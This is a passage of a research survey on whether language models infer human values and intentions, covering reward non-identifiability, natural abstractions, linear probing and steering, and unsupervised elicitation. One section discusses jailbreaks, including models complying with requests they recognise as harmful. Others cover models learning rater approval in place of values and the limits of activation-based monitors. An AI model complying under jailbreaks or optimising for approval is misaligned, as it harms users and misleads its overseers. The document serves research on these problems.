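They also prove that if a sensible pair fits, reversing both its rewards and its planner gives a pair of similar complexity. This may be the less worrying result in practice. The usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so if the two reversals took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about 1,000 times less likely. But that prior would favour the fixed rule over both pairs, by a far larger margin if the conjecture is right.

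Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### What stays open even with a known planner

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the person acts perfectly and still found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore chose rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible,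 with a preference for small rewards. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is an assumption about people rather than something learned from them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined even when there is an unlimited amount of it. One of their results is that mistakes can be informative. Suppose people choose between two options with rewards A and B, and make more mistakes when the options are close:

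P(choose A) = 1/(1 + e^(B − A))

Under a logistic model of choice, someone who chooses a refund over a replacement 73% of the time values the refund 1 unit more, and someone who does so 95% of the time values it about 3 units more. A person who never made mistakes would choose the refund every time in both cases, so their choices would show which option they prefer but not by how much. With enough noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, one can recover the reward for everything that can actually happen, but this depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model describes.

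Behaviour without comparisons leaves more of what people want undetermined. Suppose customers who write to a shop get a refund half the time and a replacement half the time, and not writing is worth 4 to them. Maria values a refund at 10 and a replacement at 0, while Tom values a refund at 0 and a replacement at 10. Writing is worth 5 on average to each of them, so they both write. Then the shop starts giving only refunds. Writing is now worth 10 to Maria and 0 to Tom, so Tom stops. Nobody could have predicted that from data about who wrote to the shop before, however much they had.

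Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the consequences of an action change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward. The result requires rewards that depend on outcomes, as Maria's and Tom's do.

Data from more situations reduces this kind of ambiguity. Anyone who had seen Tom ignore another shop's offer of a refund would know more about him. Text covers a wide range of situations, so the problem is probably much smaller for a language model than for a robot that watches people do one task. Some of the ambiguity is also harmless, because the same action may be best under all the remaining reward functions. But more varied data doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs predict the same behavior in every situation.

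### Why a predictor might learn values anyway

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, accepts that prediction alone doesn't single out values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything the person did. The simulation would contain the person's values, but nothing would mark which part of it they were.

He argues that the same is true of trees, yet many neural networks have a single neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees. He thinks this is because real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to use summaries of whatever matters at a distance. The exact positions of a tree's cells make no difference to someone across a field, because random air movements drown out their effects.

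He calls such a summary a natural abstraction if it contains all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and if it stays much the same whatever "far away" means. *The Plan* (2025), his latest annual research update, gives the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are any use for prediction. This is a fact about the gas, so it holds for any observer, human or alien. (A natural abstraction is a relative of the causal state, which keeps whatever helps to predict any part of the future, near or far.)

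Wentworth then argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of "tree". He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple embedding of human values, one that a direction or a few neurons could pick out.

To build an AI that acts on those values, developers would then train it on data about what people want. Such data is always flawed, but the easiest way for the AI to fit it might be to use the values it already represents. Wentworth gives this a 10–20% chance if the simple embedding exists. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He bases these numbers on judgement rather than data.

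Wentworth's argument avoids the problem with simplicity because it measures simplicity differently. Armstrong and Mindermann count the bits needed to describe a planner and reward function from scratch. Wentworth's learner only has to pick out one of the concepts it already has, which might take very few bits even if human values are extremely complex. This works only if pretraining has already produced the right concept.

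The case that predicting what people do reveals what they want has gaps. Wentworth has since clarified that he is fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less sure that values themselves are, because they vary more between cultures. *The Plan* also lists as an open problem the question of which ways of representing information are natural. The theory so far covers what information a system must pass along but much less about the form that information takes, so it doesn't yet support the claim that the embedding will be simple.

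Commenters on *The Plan* raised two further problems. One argued that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not form them. This objection seems weak for language models, which could hardly predict human writing without some grasp of both. A second argued that values are spread messily through a mind, with no clear line between them and the mind's understanding of the world. This is harder to answer, because there might then be no simple embedding to find. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case, in which the translation of a human concept into a system's internal language is too large to fit in the system.

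### Text contains people's explanations

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, words are just more behaviour, so if the woman writes in her diary that she wanted a refund, that doesn't strictly rule out a planner that makes her misreport her wishes. But text also contains explanations by narrators, friends, judges and therapists. A novel's narrator might explain that she asked for a replacement because she thought a refund was impossible. To predict such sentences, a model has to learn which explanations people give, and people almost never explain a request by supposing that someone picks whatever she likes least. A model can therefore learn the normative assumptions as it learns any other fact about human writing.

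*alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes the optimistic case that a language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, so nobody has to define it in code, as researchers in 2014 thought they might have to. In one example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a model concludes that it should tell the child to ask their parents. To reach that answer, the model has to infer what the parents meant and why they might not want a stranger to correct the story. The post calls alignment tractable but not solved, since developers still have to choose good values and make them last.

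A model trained this way learns what people would say about someone's wants, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model can learn the whole range of opinions, but the next-token loss rewards it for predicting which explanation a given writer will offer, whether or not that explanation is right.

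### Values or approval?

The same difficulty arises in post-training, where a model learns from people's ratings. What raters approve of predicts their ratings better than what they value does. Wentworth hopes that the data can be good enough to point the model towards values but too noisy for it to work out how the raters behave, though he concedes that this may not be possible.

A rough calculation shows what the window depends on. Suppose a model already has a concept of human values, and picking it out from about a million other concepts takes 20 bits. Describing the raters' habits takes 1,000 bits more. Values and habits favour the same answer in 98% of comparisons, and raters depart from their own habits at random 10% of the time.

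Each rating carries at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 38 of them to find the concept of values. The raters' habits take 1,000 more bits to describe than values do, but they fit the data better by 0.05 bits per rating on average, which makes up the difference after about 20,000 ratings. A learner that prefers the shortest overall description would use values up to that point and the raters' habits from then on.

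Trained networks follow that preference only loosely, and all the numbers are invented. The window is also very sensitive to how many more bits it takes to pick out approval than values. People often write about seeking approval, so pretraining may well produce a compact concept of approval too. If approval took only 10 bits more to pick out than values, about 200 ratings would be enough to favour approval.

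Wentworth expects something similar to happen when developers try many systems and keep the ones that seem to work. Those developers would be selecting for systems that appear to do what people want, and he considers this the main way the path would fail.

### People without consistent preferences

All of this assumes people have preferences to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes the values people report. In another study, participants disagreed about which choices in a set of gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the woman would choose a refund when the shop mentions it first and a replacement when it doesn't, there may be no fact about which she prefers.

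This is less of a problem for Wentworth's argument than for inverse reinforcement learning. He doubts that human values take the form of a reward function at all, and he needs only that whatever people do have is simple to express in the model's concepts. But without a known form, nobody knows what kind of thing to look for, and he admits that researchers might not recognise the embedding "even if it were right under our noses". A linear probe doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to label its training examples, and the labels come from what people say and choose.

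### Jailbreaks as evidence

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In February 2026, Andreoletti argued in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* that jailbreaks are a good test of Wentworth's idea. The rule against helping people do serious harm is simple, common in human writing and heavily reinforced in post-training, and companies have strong reasons to get it right. If models easily picked up human values, they should have picked up this one. Yet people keep getting around it, often by rewording a request in a way that wouldn't fool a person.

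Some commenters replied that being fooled is different from having bad values. Some jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping really would be right, and a model that is fooled by it may have good values but poor judgement. This doesn't explain all jailbreaks, since some are near-gibberish strings that contain no reason to help. Andreoletti also notes that models apparently still recognise a request as harmful while complying with it.

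Another reply was that a language model can produce many characters, and a jailbreak may simply replace the well-behaved assistant with a different one. Andreoletti answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Alignment by default would require the model to keep producing the well-behaved character under pressure. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence that it doesn't, and weaker evidence that the assistant itself has the wrong values.

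Andreoletti's argument counts against Wentworth's 10–20% estimate that training gets a model to act on the values it represents, but not against the 70%. Andreoletti himself thinks the models probably understood the rule, and a model that recognises harm while helping with it has computed the relevant information but failed to use it.

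## What do probes find about intentions?

Linear probes on a model's representations can often identify what the sender of a short message wants, even when the message only implies it. Models don't always act on this information. Most of the evidence comes from artificial messages, and a probe for an intention can score well by detecting tone or topic instead.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model works out what customers are after. She collects 1,000 complaint letters, half from people who want a refund and half from people who want a repair, and labels each one. The model reads every letter, and she saves its representation h at a particular layer and position, such as the last token. The probe turns that vector into a probability:

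P(refund | h) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the model. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further a letter's representation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the writer wanting a refund.

She then has to test the probe on new letters. If each representation has 5,120 numbers, some choice of weights will almost certainly fit all 1,000 training letters perfectly, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

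High accuracy on new letters shows that the representations contain information that correlates with the label and that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the information might be missing or might be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

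A probe with enough capacity can learn to do a task itself, using the representation only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this using part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

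| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

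Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language, because a lookup table with no learned parameters could do very well on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe.

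For intentions, researchers can check for memorisation more directly by testing the probe on wordings that it never saw in training.

### Tone, topic and other cues

These checks don't rule out that a probe is detecting something that is only correlated with the label. If customers who want refunds tend to be angrier, a probe for refunds might just be detecting anger. It would do well on new letters from the same collection but fail on letters from calm customers who want refunds.

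A newer method, the encoding probe, can help to separate such cues. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing by reconstructing the representation from a set of known features. They then leave out one feature at a time and measure the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the representations that the reconstruction misses. For complaint letters, the features could be topic, tone and intention. If leaving out intention made the reconstruction no worse, an ordinary probe for intention was probably relying on the other two.

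Shen and colleagues tested this on speech models and on BERT, a text model from 2018. In BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the features for word meaning stayed in, so grammar accounted for something that vocabulary did not. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound only 70.3% of the time, yet the speech sound contributed more to the representations. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of a representation a feature accounts for.

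The encoding probe also can't show whether a model uses a feature, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that accounts for very little variance could still determine the reply.

### Testing whether the model uses it

To find out whether a feature affects what a model writes, researchers have to change the feature. The usual method is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction v to the representation while the model writes its reply:

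h′ = h + αv

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by probes both to read features and to steer models. For example, steering a model along the direction for "wants a refund" should make it reply as if the customer wanted one.

A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so the experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Even a clear success shows only that later layers respond to the direction when someone adds it. To show that the model used the information to produce its original reply, a researcher would have to remove it and see whether the reply changes.

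### Skill, age and false beliefs

Some of the earlier experiments looked for a writer's traits, which are easier to label than intentions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online chess games. The records contained only the moves, with no labels for the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished strong players from weak ones 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network with random weights, so training accounts for about 21 percentage points.

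Karvonen made the task easier by excluding players of intermediate strength, who were the majority. When the probe estimated a player's exact rating instead, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe of the untrained network.

Karvonen also steered the model toward stronger play. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, it raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The random moves may have made the model predict a weak player's moves, and the steering may have reversed that.

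This is good evidence that a model can infer a hidden trait of the people behind a text, and that the trait can affect what the model writes. But a player's skill affects moves throughout a game, so knowing it helps far more with prediction than knowing a customer's unstated wish.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about users in the 13-billion-parameter chatbot Llama 2 Chat. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The best probes recovered these traits with 94–98% accuracy.

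To get those scores, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation. The added words might have prompted the model to work out an answer it wouldn't have otherwise. A second set of probes avoided this problem by reading the end of the user's last message. These were slightly less accurate, at 91–96%, but their directions worked better for steering. GPT-4 correctly matched the steered replies to the intended traits on 93–100% of the test questions, compared with 80–93% for the first set. In one case, the chatbot had suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

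The accuracy figures may not hold for real users. When GPT-4 read the conversations, it couldn't reliably determine a user's education unless the user had stated it, yet the probe was right 96% of the time. The probe may have learned patterns specific to the models that wrote the conversations, such as how they imitate a college graduate.

Beliefs are closer to intentions, because the model has to attribute them to someone else. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave two 7-billion-parameter models stories in which a character believes something false. In a typical false-belief story, a woman puts her keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could distinguish what the character believed from what the reader knew. Steering along the probes' directions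 changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained for.

The survey also reports that a model's representation of another person's beliefs changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the change in wording shouldn't matter. Its representation of the facts, as an all-knowing reader would see them, is fairly stable.

### Praise or criticism?

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports the most direct test of intentions so far. In each of 120 messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Half the senders want recognition and half want an evaluation. The opening shows which they want. For example, one sender is proud of the birdhouse, while another would rather hear about its flaws now than later. The endings are identical, and the probe reads the model's state just before the model replies. Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and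 always tested the probe on versions not used to train it.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, as one would expect if the model computes the intention over several layers. A bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words a message contains, was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. In a version of the experiment where the wording revealed the answer, the probe scored 100% at every layer.

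The same probe was 99% accurate on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the representation forms during pretraining, before anyone trains the models to be helpful.

Kwon then tried to rule out simpler explanations. The senders who wanted an evaluation had made an explicit request, so the probe might have detected the request rather than its purpose. In a second set of messages, both groups made requests, some asking the model to celebrate with them and others asking it to be blunt. In a third set, the senders never stated their intention, but it could be inferred from details. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests a wish for appreciation, and a piece for a portfolio suggests a wish for scrutiny. Kwon also tested two other pairs of intentions.

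| What the sender wants | How the message conveys it | Models | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | States it | 6 | 100% | 46–48% |
| Recognition or evaluation | Requests it, in both cases | 4 | 96–100% | 69% |
| Recognition or evaluation | Implies it | 6 | 87–95% | 65% |
| To vent or to get a solution | States it | 2 | 97–100% | 79% |
| Support or practical help | Implies it | 6 | 71–86% | 57% |

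The probes did better than the bag of words in every row, but their results were worse when the sender only implied the intention. The 71–86% for support or practical help may best indicate how probes would do on ordinary conversation, because those messages don't state the intention or reveal it through their vocabulary.

The probes might also be detecting warmth, since a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intentions, trained a probe only on the warm ones, and tested it on the neutral ones. It was right 83% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75–80%. The probes were therefore detecting something besides warmth. But a probe trained and tested within either group was perfectly accurate, so the direction that encodes the intention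 seems to shift with the context, and a probe that works in one setting could fail badly in another.

The experiment is also narrow. The main set has 120 messages but only 16 openings, all by one author, Kwon. The trained probe classified 23 more varied messages without error, but Kwon wrote those too. The bag of words is a weak baseline because it treats "proud" and "pleased" as unrelated words. A classifier that used the meanings of individual words, but not how they combine into sentences, would be a stronger baseline.

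The senders are also fictional, so the labels record what Kwon meant each message to convey. A high score shows that the model distinguishes the messages much as Kwon does, but not that it would detect when a real customer who asks for a replacement would rather have a refund.

### When the reply ignores the intention

Qwen2.5-3B often offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. It respected their wish 65% of the time. Steering towards recognition raised this to 98%.

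| Model | Respects the wish for recognition | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

A word list determined whether each reply counted as offering feedback. As a check, Kwon and two other people rated 60 replies without knowing which ones came from the steered model. By their majority vote, the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 71% to 100% with steering.

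Kwon regards the first three models as showing the failure and the other three as having little to fix. The two larger Qwen models (14 and 32 billion parameters) did better than the smaller ones, but Mistral-7B did better than both of those larger models, so size doesn't explain everything. The probe detects the intention almost perfectly in every model, but the models differ in how they act on it, plausibly because post-training taught some of them to offer help whether or not anyone wants it. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the person was looking for, the share of replies that respected the person's wish fell from 65% to 45%. Stating explicitly what the person wanted raised it to 93%.

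These models seem to give the intention too little weight when they reply. Kwon says that they discard it, which seems too strong, because in the three models with the failure, 68–80% of people who asked for criticism got feedback, compared with 35–43% of those who wanted recognition. The replies therefore depended on what the sender wanted, or at least on the words that expressed it.

It is also unclear what the steering changed. When Kwon applied it to messages that explicitly asked for blunt criticism, the share that got feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The steering may have made the models treat these senders as people who wanted recognition, or it may simply have suppressed feedback.

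Kwon argues against suppression because the steering direction is nearly at right angles to a direction that tracks whether the reply offers feedback. This evidence isn't decisive, because later layers could respond to two very different directions in the same way. A better test would be to steer the model and then ask it what the sender wanted. If the direction represents the intention, steering should change the answer.

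Steering along the learned direction had only a slightly larger effect than steering along the strongest of 48 random directions. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages towards evaluation and towards recognition, then counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards evaluation. The learned direction gave a difference of 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the strongest random direction gave 13 and 15. Most random directions had much smaller effects, so the learned direction is unusual, but it isn't the only one that can change this behaviour.

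Support versus practical help was the pair of intentions closest to ordinary conversation. Probes could detect the intention moderately well, but there is no good evidence that the direction they learned influences the reply. Random directions often changed the replies as much as the learned direction did, which Kwon reports as a failure to find a causal effect.

### Accurate predictions without the right structure

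Accurate prediction may not mean that a model has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's law should have picked this up quickly, but this model's estimates followed a formula that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

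There was a similar result with the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a model that predicted legal moves well often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced tended to allow the same next moves as the real one. The model seemed to group positions by their legal next moves.

Linear probes can recover the board from other Othello networks quite accurately, given the right labels. The two kinds of test can disagree because a probe tests whether an observer can extract the board from the network's activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board when it learns a new task.

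A language model might likewise group customers by what they are likely to write next rather than by what they want. It may do better than the orbit model, because text includes people's explanations of each other's behaviour, and because the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained distinguished between hidden states even when those states implied the same next token. But neither these reasons nor high probe accuracy is enough to show that a language model groups customers by what they want.

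### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only features that someone thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no such labels. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

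The method has revealed at least one surprising inference about users. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker on very slight evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a likely cause in training examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Even a probe that perfectly detected the model's guess about a user's native language could therefore have been wrong about the user's actual native language.

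The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and they recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of those about details.

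That critique also reports a more worrying experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method normally begins with training on summaries written by Claude. When the experimenters used deliberately false summaries instead, the finished system still explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

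Rate-distortion theory suggests one reason. The method minimises squared error, so mentioning a faint feature may reduce the error too little to justify the extra words. In another experiment from the critique, a version that started from summaries of just the end of the text accounted for 67% of the variance. The broader summaries, which are more likely to mention a writer's intention, therefore seem to have added only about 3 percentage points. A description that doesn't mention an intention is weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred one.

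Anthropic has nevertheless made this kind of work a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

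## What do models retain about preferences and moral judgements?

Base models retain a lot of information about which actions most people consider wrong and which replies most raters like, and researchers can extract much of it without labels. It is much less clear whether base models also retain how people weigh one good thing against another, or what a minority prefers.

### Extracting judgements without labels

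Researchers have to test base models to find out what pretraining retains, since a chatbot's judgements might come from post-training. But a base model only continues text, so it may follow a question about whether an action is wrong with another question. Examples with correct answers would show it the format, but would also teach it some of the judgements the test is supposed to measure.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a way around this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The model labels the examples itself, and ICM searches for the set of labels that fits together best. The score for a set of labels D is

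U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each example, ICM hides the label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as ranking reply A above reply B and also B above A. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

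Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the examples labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for those two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
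4. Keep the change if U goes up. If U goes down, keep it only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then put the finished labels in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

Mutual predictability is closely related to code length. Suppose there are 100 moral claims, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 once it has seen the others. At that rate the labels take about 15 bits to encode, compared with 100 bits for labels chosen by tossing a coin. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the connection formal: the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description, given the pretrained model. (ICM's score differs slightly, because it predicts each label from all the others and not just from the earlier ones.)

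The score also counts contradictions, because calling every claim true would take even fewer bits. When Wen's group removed the contradiction count, ICM almost always gave every example in one of their three main datasets the same label.

### Moral judgements in four base models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, one Mistral and one OLMo2. The first test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched people's judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance. ICM's labels were also more accurate than the answers from the chatbot versions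 of the same models.

The second test, ETHICS, covers several kinds of moral judgement. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of judgement | Example | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Was it clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat? | 65% | 86% |
| Duty | Is not being in the mood a reasonable excuse for skipping a meeting? | about 58% | about 80% |
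| Justice | Does cleaning the boss's house every day earn someone a new car? | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian | Is hide-and-seek with a little brother more pleasant if he giggles, or if it tires him out enough to nap? | 52% | 60% |

The utilitarian items were also the hardest for the other models. ICM raised Mistral's accuracy on them from 49% to 60%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 76% to 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. That doesn't fit the example very well, which only involves choosing the nicer of two afternoons. In this report's terms, the example is about a preference, while the other three are about values. Pretraining may contain less evidence about the comparison, because people often write that something was wrong but seldom compare two pleasant afternoons. The larger Llama model did much better than the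 smaller one even without ICM, which suggests that capacity matters too.

Some of the improvement from ICM probably has nothing to do with morality, because a prompt full of labelled examples shows a base model that it should answer "True" or "False", which it would have to guess if asked directly. But the format doesn't reveal which claims are true, so the 86% must come largely from information the model already had.

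The models' training data may include some of the test answers, because some ETHICS items come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly. This matters less for the question of what training keeps than it would in most evaluations, since a memorized verdict is still a retained moral judgement. But it would mean that the scores overstate how well the models judge new cases. The two tests also overlap, since Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS.

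### Preferences between replies

Wen's group tested preferences more directly with Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies. The model had to pick the more helpful and harmless reply in each pair, and they counted its choice as correct if it matched the majority of four human raters. Llama-3.1-70B reached 68.0% after fine-tuning on ICM's labels, compared with 65.5% after fine-tuning on human labels, one per pair. The preference labels ICM drew from the base model were therefore at least as useful for training as a single rater's.

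Neither number is high, and ordinary disagreement between raters could account for part of the remaining error. An earlier method, which looks for a linear direction that gives logically consistent answers, reached only 53% on the same data. It also uses no labels, so its low score doesn't show that a linear probe trained on people's choices would do badly.

Wen and colleagues tested whether other labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, mistakes included.

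They also designed a test that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen's group conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model, meaning roughly that the model would apply it to the task without being told to.

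This result is unsurprising, because nothing in the model or the prompt could have revealed what this imaginary person likes. It doesn't show what happens in the more interesting case where the model has the relevant information but another concept is more salient. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) provides some evidence about that case. Every prompting and probing method it studies did worse when the data contained a highly salient feature unrelated to the truth, and the methods were often overconfident on normative questions. If angry letters differ a lot from polite ones, a search for coherent labels might sort customers by tone instead of by what they would prefer.

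### A reward function in the logits?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models*, arguing that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward function. They call it the endogenous reward and argue that developers can extract it without further training.

Their argument starts from the logits. Let Q(s, a) be the logit for token a after text s. With the usual settings, the probability of the token is

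π(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / e^V(s), where V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s,a′)

The sum covers every possible next token a′. One form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose actions by exactly this rule, with Q standing for the reward of an action plus the value of everything it leads to. Fitting that Q to human text means making the text as probable as possible, and pretraining does the same. The logits are therefore a valid solution for Q. To get the reward for a single token, subtract the value of the text that results from it:

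r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the text with the new token added. When the rewards for a whole reply are added up, each V cancels except the first, so

total reward = ln π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so ranking replies by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

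Suppose that when customers ask for a refund after thirty days, 80% of shops send one standard refusal and 20% send one standard acceptance. A model that predicts this correctly gives the refusal a reward ln 4 higher than the acceptance, although nearly every customer would prefer the acceptance. The derivation assumes that the writer of the text mostly does what they want, so if the writer is the shop, the reward describes the shop's preferences at best. Longer replies also tend to get a lower total reward, because each additional token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below 1.

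Li's group accept that nobody can recover the true reward from behaviour alone, for the reason given by Armstrong and Mindermann and others. They prove a narrower result, which assumes that the writers choose by the rule above and that the model's log-probabilities are never off by more than ε at any token. Under these assumptions, the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2 for replies of H tokens. Since the difference can never exceed 1, the bound is informative for a 500-token reply only if the model's error is below about 0.4% at every token, however rare.

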